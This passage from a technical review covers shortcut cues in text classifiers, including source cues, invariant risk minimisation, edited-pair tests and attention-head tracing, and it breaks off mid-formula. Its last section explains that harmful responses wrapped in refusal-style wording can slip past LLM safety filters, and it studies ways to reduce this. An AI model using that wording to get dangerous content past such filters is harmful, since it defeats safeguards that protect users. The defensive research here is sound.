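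Accuracy fell from about 80% to 62.7% with adversarial training alone and to 67.6% with the selector. Chun and colleagues attribute the original accuracy to reliance on source cues. But they split the data randomly, so the results can't show how much of the drop came from no longer using source cues and how much from discarding useful content. They acknowledge that some source cues may be real evidence of an article's leaning. A test on unseen outlets would have shown whether the new classifier was better.

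### Checking whether the source is still recoverable

An encoder can retain information about the source even if the source predictor does no better than chance by the end of training. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed this kind of failure in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a network to classify the sentiment of tweets while hiding whether each tweet was in African-American or Standard American English, which they used as a proxy for the writer's race. The two groups were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

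In the sentiment task, the network's own predictor of the tweet author's group fell to 49.0% accuracy. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with the same design on the same data. It scored 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. In a second task, detecting whether a tweet mentioned another user, a new predictor of the author's group scored 63.1%. Without adversarial training, group predictors scored 64.5% on the original tweets in the sentiment task and 71.5% in the mention task, so the method removed some of the information about the group but far from all of it.

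A likely reason is that the encoder only has to make the current predictor fail, and that predictor must keep adjusting as the encoder changes. A new predictor is trained on the output of a fixed encoder. Strengthening the adversarial training did not solve the problem. With λ at 5, the sentiment classifier did no better than guessing. Using five source predictors together reduced the new predictor's score from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the model could not be trained on the main task.

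Elazar and Goldberg therefore recommend testing the finished encoder with a newly trained predictor, preferably on unseen data. When Chun and colleagues did this, the new predictor identified the outlet an average of 65% of the time with ordinary classifiers, 45% with their sentence selector, and 40% when they added a penalty for revealing the source.

Such a test, often called a probe, can also exaggerate the problem. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) explains that a probe can use any feature correlated with the cue. If one newspaper writes mostly about defence, for example, a probe can identify it by topic even when the encoder has removed its house style. A successful probe shows that the source is recoverable, but developers still need to test the classifier on held-out sources to find out whether this harms it.

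### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation, introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), doesn't need the cue to be labelled in each text. Developers instead divide the training data into environments, which are parts of the data in which the cue predicts the label to different degrees. To penalise relationships that vary between them, the usual form of the method minimises the sum, over all environments, of

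R + λ(dR/dw)².

R is the average loss in an environment, and w is a number that multiplies the classifier's output (its log-odds). Although w is always 1, the derivative of R with respect to w shows whether the loss in that environment would fall if the classifier were more or less confident. If a relationship is equally reliable everywhere, the same level of confidence suits every environment, and all the derivatives can be zero.

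Suppose a cue matches the label in 70% of texts in one environment and 90% in another, while a feature of the content matches it in 80% of texts in both. A classifier that uses only the cue and one that uses only the content would each minimize their total loss by assigning their answers a probability of 80%. Both losses would be 1.00, so ordinary training would not favor the content. But the classifier that uses the cue is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. Its derivatives are 0.139 and −0.139, which add a penalty of 3.8 when λ is 100, while the classifier that uses the content has no penalty.

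*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tested this method on three classification tasks, each with three kinds of artificial shortcut. In most tests, the cue matched the label in 70% of the texts in one training environment and 90% in the other. The researchers reversed the cue in the test texts. Classifiers trained to ignore the cue were 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate on these texts than classifiers trained the ordinary way. They were 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate when the cue still held.

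Two of the nine tests used length as the shortcut. In the news-topic test, the researchers matched each of four topics with a different quarter of the range of article lengths. In the film-genre test, most romances had long descriptions and most thrillers had short ones, and trimming would not have removed this pattern. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Length cue in test | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
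|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | As in training | 92.6 | 88.1 |
| News topic | Reversed | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Film genre | As in training | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| Film genre | Reversed | 20.9 | 70.1 |

The method also worked on a naturally occurring cue. In a collection of biographies, gender was linked to profession, and the researchers resampled the texts to vary the strength of this link. When they reversed the link, the method averaged 78.8% accuracy over ten pairs of professions, compared with 43.4% for ordinary training.

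These results are probably better than a developer could expect in practice, because the researchers chose λ by comparing scores on texts with the cue reversed, which a developer might not have. They also trained only a final layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, and a fully trained encoder might behave differently. The paper's results are also inconsistent for shortcuts in which a hidden factor influences both the cue and the label. In the main results, invariant risk minimisation does better than ordinary training in all three of these tests, but in the table used to choose λ, ordinary training is better throughout. The length results don't have this inconsistency.

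Choosing environments is harder with real data. The method had no advantage when the cue was equally strong in both environments. The paper also cites earlier studies that used natural divisions, such as genres of text, and found little or no benefit. Individual outlets would be poor environments for political leaning, because nearly all of an outlet's articles have the same label. Developers would need to group outlets so that the groups had similar proportions of each label, but the same writing habits were linked to different leanings in different groups.

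A strong penalty can also overcorrect. In film reviews where one actor's name usually appeared with praise and another's with criticism, setting λ to 100 raised accuracy with misleading names from 57.4% to 67.1% but lowered it on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. At that setting, misleading names made the classifier more accurate on positive reviews, so the names still affected its decisions, but in the opposite direction.

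### Reweighting groups

When developers can identify the cue in each text, they can group the texts by label and cue and give smaller groups more weight. Suppose a collection has 900 long and 100 short romances, and 100 long and 900 short thrillers. If each short romance and long thriller counts nine times as much as each long romance and short thriller, all four groups have equal weight, and length no longer predicts genre.

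Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead focuses training on whichever group has the highest loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) found that large networks need strong regularisation (limits on how closely they fit the training data) for this to work. Without it, good results on every training group may not carry over to new texts.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes another weakness. If one group has many wrong labels, that group's loss stays high and the network may learn the errors. This is a serious risk with source-level labels, which are wrong for exactly those articles that differ from their outlet.

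Researchers often test these methods on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, in which mentions of identities such as "Muslim" or "black" can act as cues. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) sorts the comments into four groups by whether they are toxic and whether they mention any listed identity. The main score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. Other studies use eight separate identities and 16 groups, so their scores aren't directly comparable with this paper's.

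Some methods try to find the difficult texts without group labels. Just Train Twice, for example, trains an ordinary classifier, then trains a second one with more weight on the texts the first got wrong. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) uses an ordinary classifier to divide the data into environments. These methods work if the ordinary classifier relies mainly on the cue, but if it has learned the content, the texts it finds difficult may be ambiguous or mislabelled. The comparison in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) shows that methods that train without group labels may still need them in the validation data to choose settings.

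*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared several methods on CivilComments without using group labels. Worst-group accuracy was 53.3% with ordinary training and 55.6% with Just Train Twice. Learning from Failure, which uses a deliberately biased network to find difficult texts, lowered it to 49.4%. Simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did better than either method, at 58.1%. With group labels, the gains can be larger but depend on the task. In *UNMASK* (2026), retraining only the final layer on balanced data worked best on CivilComments but did not help on natural language inference.

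### Whether generative classifiers avoid shortcuts

A generative classifier had the highest worst-group accuracy in that comparison, 61.4%. It estimates the probability of the text given each label, whereas an ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given the text. To build one, developers train a language model on texts that each begin with their label. To classify a new text, they put each possible label in front of it and choose the one that makes the text most probable. Li and colleagues argue that such a model has to learn the whole text rather than just an easy cue.

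The Amazon study *Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. It compared BERT with a generative classifier based on GPT-2, and with a "pseudo-generative" version that puts the label after the text and predicts it as the next word. The table gives worst-group accuracy on CivilComments in per cent. The researchers trained the small, medium and large models from scratch.

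| Classifier | Small | Medium | Large | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.1 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| Generative GPT-2 | 0.0 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| Pseudo-generative GPT-2 | 3.8 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 40.6 |

The small generative model's overall accuracy of 88.6% and weighted F1 of 0.833 are what a program would get by labeling every comment non-toxic, so its score of zero is not evidence of a shortcut. Another small model in the study had the same three scores.

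Class balance may also explain part of the disagreement between the two papers. Most comments in CivilComments are non-toxic, so a classifier that flags more comments can improve on the toxic groups while its overall accuracy falls. Li and colleagues chose their models by class-balanced accuracy, and their generative classifier was only 79.8% accurate overall, compared with 90.6% for ordinary training. Kasa and colleagues chose theirs by weighted F1, which gives most weight to non-toxic comments. Both papers would have had to compare the classifiers at matched false-alarm rates to separate this effect from shortcut use.

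Kasa and colleagues also had a language model rewrite film reviews in either Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the most extreme training set, 90% of reviews were either positive and in slang or negative and in Shakespearean English. When the test set's styles were assigned at random, worst-group accuracy was close to zero for the generative classifier and about 27% for BERT. The paper gives an overall accuracy of about 90% for both, which can't come from the same test. If each of the four combinations of sentiment and style makes up about a quarter of the reviews, a classifier that gets one of them entirely wrong can't exceed about 75%.

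In their most controlled experiment, which used artificial numerical data and two small networks of nearly equal size, the generative network also relied more on the cue. They suggest that a model of the whole text has to model the cue too, so it assigns low probability to texts without the expected cue. Developers therefore can't assume that a generative classifier will avoid shortcuts.

### When the cue and the label coincide

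No training method can help if the cue and the label always match. In ISOT, one news agency supplied all the real articles, so a source predictor that distinguishes the agency from the other sites has the same task as the label predictor. If both do it equally well, S equals Y, and the encoder's objective becomes (1 − λ)Y. The encoder then learns the distinction between real and fake articles if λ is below 1 and removes it if λ is above 1.

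The other methods fail on such a collection too. Triplets can't be formed because no outlet has both real and fake articles. The groups that need more weight, such as fake articles from the agency, are empty. Invariant risk minimisation can't detect a difference between environments because the cue is perfectly reliable in all of them.

*ZIN* (2022) proves more generally that the same data can come from different processes, and that a feature that is a stable predictor in one can be a shortcut in another. Even when the cue and label sometimes disagree, the texts and labels alone don't show which feature a classifier should use. Developers have to supply that information by naming the cue or dividing the data into suitable environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that, in the setting it analyses, a division is suitable only if every component of the cue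 differs between some of the environments. House style has many components, so two environments may not be enough.

The remedy for a collection like ISOT is to add articles whose labels differ from their source's usual label. Even a small share can help, since the triplets that raised BERT's accuracy by 15 points all relied on the 3% of articles whose labels differed from their outlet's.

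## Adversarial testing: changing the cue and keeping the content

A classifier may still rely on the cue, whichever training method the developer chooses. The most direct check is to take a text, change only the cue and see whether the classifier's answer changes. Unlike a test on held-out sources, this isolates the effect of the cue.

### Why a correlation is not enough

*UNMASK* measured how strongly various cues predict the label in MNLI, a collection of premise and hypothesis pairs similar to SNLI. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the hypothesis contains a negation word. Like a high cue-only score, this odds ratio describes the dataset and doesn't show that a classifier trained on it uses negation words.

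The same study found layout cues in RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In one part of the collection, answers with more than three bullet points were more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.11). In another, answers with section headings were more likely to be preferred (odds ratio 2.83). The researchers didn't test any models on these answers, so the figures don't show that any model relies on these cues.

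A classifier's predictions on ordinary texts don't show whether it relies on a particular cue, either. Suppose a classifier calls 90% of the articles that mention Reuters reliable, but only 50% of the others. It may be responding to the name, or to the quoted officials and exact dates that agency reports also tend to contain. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) make the same point about reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Comparing the average scores of texts with and without some property also measures the effect of everything that usually accompanies that property.

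An edited pair avoids this problem because the two texts differ only in the cue. Khan and colleagues used such pairs in controlled experiments. They gave language models two stories with the same meaning under different outlets' names and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They also asked the models directly which outlets were better. Agreement between the direct answers and the choices varied widely across models and types of source, so asking a model about its preferences can't replace testing them.

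### Flip rate and change in probability

The flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted label changes when only the cue changes. The mean change in predicted probability also counts shifts that are too small to change the label. If f(x) is the probability the classifier assigns to a given label for text x, and x′ is the edited version, the mean change is the sum of (f(x′) − f(x)) over all n pairs, divided by n.

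In the invented example below, one classifier estimates the probability that an article is reliable before and after the developer adds a well-known outlet's name. Another estimates the probability that an email is spam before and after the developer turns its paragraphs into a bulleted list. Both use a threshold of 0.5.

| Text and edit | Before | After | Change | Label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
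| Article 1, name added | 0.30 | 0.62 | +0.32 | yes |
| Article 2, name added | 0.45 | 0.71 | +0.26 | yes |
| Article 3, name added | 0.80 | 0.93 | +0.13 | no |
| Article 4, name added | 0.10 | 0.19 | +0.09 | no |
| Email 1, bullets added | 0.48 | 0.54 | +0.06 | yes |
| Email 2, bullets added | 0.53 | 0.45 | −0.08 | yes |
| Email 3, bullets added | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 | no |
| Email 4, bullets added | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.01 | no |

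The flip rate is 50% for both edits, but the mean change is +0.20 for the outlet's name and zero for the bullets. Adding the name always raises the probability of "reliable". Adding bullets barely changes the probability, and flips two labels only because those emails were already close to the threshold. Developers therefore need both the flip rate and the mean change, and should count flips in each direction separately. Adding a reputable name can't flip the label of an article that the classifier already calls reliable, so a test set full of such articles would have a low flip rate even if the name had a large effect on the probability.

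Adding a cue to texts that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from texts that have it. The flip rate is how often changing the cue changes the classifier's answer. A low flip rate doesn't show that the classifier works well, since one that always gives the same answer never flips. Even if 100 independent pairs produce no flips, the true flip rate could still be about 3%.

### Separating the cue from the rest of the edit

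The test works only if the edit preserves the correct label and changes nothing else the classifier might respond to. Swapping one outlet's name for another usually meets both conditions. Changing a text's tone or length means rewriting it. Developers usually use a language model for this, and such models also correct spelling and grammar and drop details.

Reber and colleagues showed how much these side effects can matter. They added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel, and then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews so that the first letter changed from a vowel to a consonant or the reverse. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. For one review that had begun with a vowel, the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if changing the first letter had raised the score by two points.

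Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that began with a vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have had their errors corrected, so comparing them gives the right answer, a difference of zero. The method also worked on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. As the researchers selected reviews to strengthen the correlation between length and positive sentiment, comparing averages suggested a growing effect of length, but the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero.

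Double rewriting assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions. This is doubtful for length, because a model that lengthens a text may invent details and one that shortens it may remove evidence. The earlier test on machine-written Russian showed such an imbalance.

A more general safeguard is a control edit that changes about as much of the text but leaves the cue alone. Suppose replacing the outlet's name flips the classifier's label on 36 of 200 articles (18%), and replacing another organisation's name in the same articles flips 10 (5%). About 13 points of the flip rate then come from the outlet's name. If the control edits had flipped 34, the flips would reflect general instability rather than reliance on the outlet's name. To match the sizes of the edits, developers can use the measure in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026),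 which counts the tokens that differ and adjusts for the length of the text.

### UNMASK: finding and testing cues automatically

A developer can only edit a cue after thinking of it. *UNMASK* has a language model propose the cues, in four stages:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text. On MNLI it proposed 625.
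2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the programs do what their descriptions promise, and the pipeline removes near-duplicates. It runs the remaining 172 on 5,000 examples and keeps those that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. The ten best go on to the next stage.
3. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without being told the intended answer. The pipeline counts a cue as confirmed if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three points on average and the result is statistically significant.
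4. The same programs sort the training data into groups by cue and label, which developers use to retrain the classifier.

On MNLI, the edited pairs confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows six of the ten cues and the mean change in BERT's probability for each, in percentage points.

| Cue | Predicts | Odds ratio | Mean change | Pairs | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
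| The two sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | both |
| "Is", "are", "was" or "there" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
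| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | neither |

The cue with the highest odds ratio failed for both models because only 27 pairs were available, too few for a reliable test. Removing it still changed BERT's probability by more than removing two of the confirmed cues did. The cue is therefore a poor example of what the researchers take it to show, that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, although this is true in general.

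Some of the measured changes may not come from shortcuts. A reviewer checked 50 of the edited MNLI pairs and found that five no longer clearly had their original label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If a classifier responded correctly to such edits, and its probability fell by 80 points each time, a 10% rate would lower the average by 8 points without any shortcut, which is as large as the measured effect of negation. Control edits would show how much any rewording moves the classifier, though they wouldn't fix this problem, and the study reports none. RoBERTa was tested on the same edited pairs, which allows a partial check. Its probability barely changed on the pairs for the fourth cue in the table, so those edits probably didn't change the labels, and BERT probably does use the cue.

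The edits can also leave part of a cue in place. In one example about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o replaced "no one knows this construction style" with "this construction style is unknown", and "neither" with "cannot". The program that detects negation lists "can't" but not "cannot", so it accepted the edit, though the sentence is as negative as before. The test would underestimate BERT's reliance on negation for such pairs. It may overestimate the effect of a single cue in other pairs, because GPT-4o removed all the listed cues in a text together.

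### Whether the cue is a shortcut at all

Edited pairs show whether a classifier uses a feature, but not whether it should. On CivilComments, the collection of toxic and non-toxic comments, the pairs confirmed that both models used all ten cues. Removing mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation from comments lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points. These mentions are clearly shortcuts, since mentioning a religion isn't toxic. But the largest change, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are good evidence of toxicity.

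The researchers also ran the pipeline on two collections of film reviews, where the strongest patterns were words such as "terrible" and "excellent". Thirteen patterns had enough examples to test. The edited pairs confirmed none of them, and the average change was under one point. The researchers expected this because such words are what the task measures, and they treat the result as a sign that the test works. That doesn't follow, because a sentiment classifier should use these words and a test of use should detect it. The change was more likely small because every edit had to preserve the sentiment, so a review that lost "terrible" was still negative in other words. The result shows that BERT didn't depend on any one of these word lists, though it comes from a single training run.

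### Retraining on the confirmed cues

The main test of retraining was HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the hypothesis follows from the premise only half the time. BERT, which had learned to treat shared words as a sign of entailment, scored 52.41%. The best method raised this by 12.58 points to 64.99%. It trains the main model alongside a small one that receives only the cues, so the main model gains little from learning them. It also gives more weight to rare combinations of cue and label. RoBERTa started at 74.48% and gained only 4.08 points.

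BERT's accuracy rose from 1.4% to 19.3% on pairs where the hypothesis was a continuous stretch of the premise but didn't follow from it. It still got about four out of five of these pairs wrong, so the shortcut had weakened but still affected its predictions.

On CivilComments, group reweighting with the discovered cues raised worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84% for BERT and from 55.66% to 72.12% for RoBERTa. An earlier study reached 70.1% using identity labels assigned by people, so the automatic rules seem to be about as good, although the researchers took that figure from the earlier paper without rerunning its method. The edited pairs contributed little to this gain. A stricter test, which removed one cue at a time, rejected one of the ten cues for BERT, and leaving that cue out changed worst-group accuracy from 70.67% to 71.84%, well within the variation between training runs.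 Most of the benefit came from finding the cues. Groups based on single words that passed the same statistical filter gave 68.19%.

### Reversing a cue across the whole test set

Researchers can also link a cue to the label in training and reverse the link in testing, as in the earlier experiments on length, instead of editing texts one at a time. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou et al., 2024), the source of the earlier results on formal and casual style, introduced a benchmark of this kind. It has seven types of cue in three classes: the occurrence of a word or category of words, writing style, and the mention of an unrelated concept.

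The simplest cue was the word "honestly", added to none of the one-star Yelp reviews, a quarter of the two-star ones, and so on up to all of the five-star ones. BERT chose the right rating for 63.4% of test reviews with the same pattern and 36.4% with the pattern reversed. A less obvious cue was a sentence stating where the review was written, which named a country for high ratings and a city for low ones. The test reviews used countries and cities that weren't in the training reviews, but reversing the pattern still lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 38.1%. BERT had learned to distinguish countries from cities, so a list of forbidden words would not have caught this shortcut.

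The concept cues came from beer reviews. The task was to predict the rating for how the beer felt in the mouth, and in training the researchers attached aroma comments that had the same rating. When they attached aroma comments with a different rating in the test, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 69.5%.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, applied the idea to misinformation, using 16 datasets and seven detectors. Two are prompted language models, two are BERT and DeBERTa with a small trained network on top, and three use methods intended to reduce bias.

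The first experiments tested natural cues: sentiment, subjective style, topic and perplexity (how predictable a language model finds the text). For sentiment, a training set might contain negative fake stories and positive real ones, and the test set the opposite. On Pheme, a collection of rumours from Twitter, DeBERTa's accuracy was 31.0% with sentiment reversed, compared with 89.7% after training on a random selection of the same size. Reversing perplexity lowered it from 82.5% to 42.1%. On other datasets the reversal made no difference, and in one case accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. Some of this variation is probably chance, since the two sentiment scores for Pheme match 9 and 26 correct answers out of 29, which suggests a very small test set.

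For a more controlled test, they had Llama 3 rewrite the texts to add a cue. The first three numeric columns show average percentage accuracy over the 16 datasets when the cue is reversed in the test. The last column shows BERT's accuracy with the best of the three remedies described below.

| Added cue | Prompted Llama 3 | DeBERTa | BERT | BERT with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary test) | 58.8 | 80.2 | 78.1 | – |
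| General rewriting | 54.8 | 11.2 | 17.3 | 44.1 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 52.6 | 19.2 | 9.1 | 40.0 |
| Formal or informal tone | 56.4 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| Simple or complex words | 56.9 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 63.4 |
| Young or old author | 53.8 | 74.6 | 73.4 | 71.8 |
| Male or female author | 53.6 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 71.5 |

An accuracy of 7% is much worse than guessing and shows that BERT was following the cue almost every time. The edits in the last two rows serve as unplanned controls. Three experts could rarely tell which texts Llama 3 had written as a young or old person, or as a man or a woman, so these rewrites contained almost no usable cue. Accuracy on them fell by only about 4 to 6 points, so rewriting alone can't explain the much larger drops in the other rows.

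These results show how easily the detectors learn a cue, but they exaggerate how much the detectors would rely on one in practice. The added cue matched the label every time in training, so the detectors had no reason to learn truthfulness rather than tone. The researchers also conclude that prompted language models are robust because they capture deeper meaning. A simpler explanation is that these models were never trained on the altered data, so they couldn't learn the false link. They were also poor detectors on the ordinary test, where they scored 53.9% and 58.8%.

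The remedy is to have a language model rewrite every text, both before training and when the detector is in use. The model can paraphrase the text, summarise its facts or make its sentiment neutral. Summaries worked best against sentiment cues, and paraphrases against word-choice cues. The largest reported gain, 838%, is one bias-reducing detector's rise from 6.8% to 63.9%. That is a big improvement, but the percentage is so high mainly because the starting score was close to zero. Two of BERT's scores are still below 50%, so the cue still outweighed the content in those cases. Where there was no cue to remove, rewriting lowered BERT's scores by 2 to 4 points.

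### Tracing a cue to attention heads

The tests so far use only the classifier's inputs and outputs. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) looked for the parts of a network that carry a cue. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after adding one actor's name to a few positive reviews and another's to a few negative ones. The names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews. In testing, adding the name from the negative training reviews to positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84.1% to 54.3%. Adding the name from the positive training reviews to negative reviews lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 33.4%. When the names appeared in 1% of training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name.

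To trace the effect, the researchers ran the model on a review containing the "negative" actor's name and, as a closely matched control, on the same review with a random name of equal length. They then copied the output of individual components from one run into the other and measured how the preference for each label changed. A few attention heads, the components that move information between word positions, had the largest effect. They detected the name and shifted the result towards its label, regardless of the rest of the review.

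Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points, and switching these heads off reduced that loss to 6 points. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. Accuracy recovered almost completely on positive reviews with the "negative" actor, but was still 11 points below normal on negative reviews with the "positive" actor. Copying over the suspected route alone reproduced only 57% of the effect in positive reviews, so the name also influenced the model in other ways.

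GPT-2 is small and old, and a name is an unusually compact cue. House style is much more diffuse and may not pass through a few attention heads that a developer can switch off. The method is still useful for finding cues that nobody has identified, because it scores each word by how strongly the important heads use it. On unaltered reviews, these scores picked out ratings such as "4/10", a known shortcut in this collection.

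### Cues that the tests leave out

Passing a test for one cue provides little assurance that a classifier will pass a test for another. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark included A2R, a method that bases its decision on a few selected sentences. On Yelp reviews, reversing the country and city cue lowered A2R's macro-F1 only from 0.505 to 0.501, but reversing formal and casual style lowered it from 0.511 to 0.191. A2R could avoid the place cue by not selecting the one sentence that contained it, but the style cue affected every sentence it could select.

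Automatic search also misses some cues. *UNMASK* can find only cues that fit into a short program, which excludes topic and most of house style. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can cover every shortcut. Tests on held-out sources are therefore still necessary, because accuracy can fall there even when nobody has identified the cue responsible.

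## Wording and style cues in output safety filters, and how they are reduced

In a safety filter's training data, most harmless responses to dangerous requests are refusals from models with safety training, and most harmful ones come from models that comply. A cautious or apologetic tone therefore predicts the label "harmless", but a response can sound cautious and still contain dangerous instructions.

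### How refusals came to match the label

This can happen even in a carefully balanced dataset. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built WildGuardMix, a widely used training set for safety filters, by sending prompts to several language models with an instruction either to refuse or to comply. They kept matching refusals and compliances for each prompt, so a filter can't predict the label from the prompt alone. But for harmful prompts, the refusal is harmless and the compliance is usually harmful, so this matching also makes tone a strong cue.

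The researchers also had GPT-4 write responses of the types that an early version of their classifier had mislabelled, mostly ones that complied but added caveats and warnings. Nearly all of these responses answered harmless prompts. A filter could learn from them that a cautious response isn't always a refusal, but hardly any of them show that a cautious response can be harmful.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted how often refusals and harm labels coincide in WildGuardMix and in GR-Train, a training set for filters that write out their reasoning before deciding. The table covers only responses to harmful prompts.

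| Response and label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

A cue-only baseline that labels every refusal unharmful and every compliance harmful would be right on 89% of WildGuardMix and 93% of GR-Train. Always choosing the more common label would give 61% and 52%. A filter can therefore come close to a good training score without learning to recognise dangerous content.

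The counts come from refusal labels, which may not match the wording of the responses. An annotator may reasonably label a response that apologises and then answers as a compliance. Rao and colleagues also used GPT-4 to check many responses and recategorised those that didn't match their intended type, which could have moved a harmful "refusal" into the other group. The zero in the table therefore doesn't prove that no harmful response in WildGuardMix contains refusal wording. A search of the harmful responses or a bag-of-words baseline could settle this.

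In tests on edited responses, Feng and colleagues found that filters can mistake refusal language for safety.

### More varied safe examples

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) started with the opposite imbalance in *Aegis2.0*. They had collected responses from Mistral-7B-v0.1, which complied with many harmful requests, so their training set contained too few refusals. To fill the gap, they had Gemma-2-27B write 5,200 safe responses, about 30% of the 17,368 prompt-response pairs in the final collection. They asked it to vary its strategy by refusing directly, offering a different kind of help, explaining the possible consequences, providing educational information, or moving the conversation to a safer topic.

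Feng and colleagues tested two filters trained on Aegis2.0 or on data derived from it. Adding refusal wording to harmful responses raised their failure rate by at most 1.4 points more than adding neutral sentences did. The difference was much larger for filters trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the varied responses caused the difference, because the filters also had different underlying models and training methods. Feng and colleagues counted refusals and harm labels in the other two collections but not in Aegis2.0. Ghosh and colleagues trained a version of their filter without the 5,200 responses, which would be the right comparison, but tested it only on ordinary benchmarks. Its average F1 on four tests was 0.803, compared with 0.808 for the full version. On responses from Aegis2.0's own test set, it scored slightly higher than the full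 version (0.876 versus 0.866). Such benchmarks probably contain few harmful responses with refusal wording, so a filter could rely heavily on that wording and still score well.

Variety alone may not be enough. Suppose a collection has 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful responses, and refusal wording occurs in 900 of the harmless ones and 10 of the harmful ones. The rule in the table below labels a response harmless if it contains refusal wording and harmful if it doesn't.

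| Change to the invented collection | Accuracy of the rule | Odds that a response with refusal wording is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 90 to 1 |
| 450 refusals replaced by other safe responses | 72% | 45 to 1 |
| Refusal wording in 90 more harmful responses | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| Both changes | 67.5% | 4.5 to 1 |

Adding more varied safe responses makes the rule much less accurate, so the filter has to learn something else to do well in training. But a response with refusal wording is still almost certain to be harmless, so the filter can classify such responses well by relying on the wording alone. Adding harmful responses with refusal wording addresses this. They serve the same purpose as the rare articles that differed from their outlet's leaning in Baly and colleagues' experiment, and fairly few of them can make a large difference. Developers would do best to add both kinds of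 example, but the 5,200 responses in Aegis2.0 were all safe.

A filter could also learn to treat Gemma's style as a sign of safety, since Gemma wrote all of the additions and Mistral wrote the rest. Having several models write both safe and harmful responses would reduce this risk.

Aegis2.0 also tests the effect of copying labels from the question to the answer. Human annotators labelled whole conversations, so a conversation could count as unsafe because of the user's request even if the model refused. For these conversations, Ghosh and colleagues had three language models vote on whether the response itself was harmful. A filter trained on the conversation labels instead had an F1 for responses of 0.511 on WildGuard's test set, compared with at least 0.75 for the versions trained on the models' votes. However, the team chose the three models and their prompts partly by how closely the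 results matched an existing filter's labels, so the votes may repeat some of that filter's mistakes.

### Switching off components that carry the cue

Collecting new data and retraining a filter is expensive, and many developers use filters whose training data they can't change. Feng and colleagues therefore looked for the parts of a finished filter that carry the refusal cue. They considered attention heads and the neurons in the layers between them. Their method has four steps:

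1. Find harmful responses that the filter flags as written but passes once they contain refusal wording. They selected up to 300 of these edited responses from WildGuardMix.
2. Add 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary compliances, along with the filter's normal answers to them, so that the filter keeps its normal behaviour.
3. Give every head and neuron a gate that assigns it to either a "keep" group or a "remove" group. Training adjusts only the gates, so that the "keep" group gives the normal answers and the "remove" group reproduces the mistakes.
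4. Permanently switch off the "remove" group.

The loss for the third step is

10K + R + 10P,

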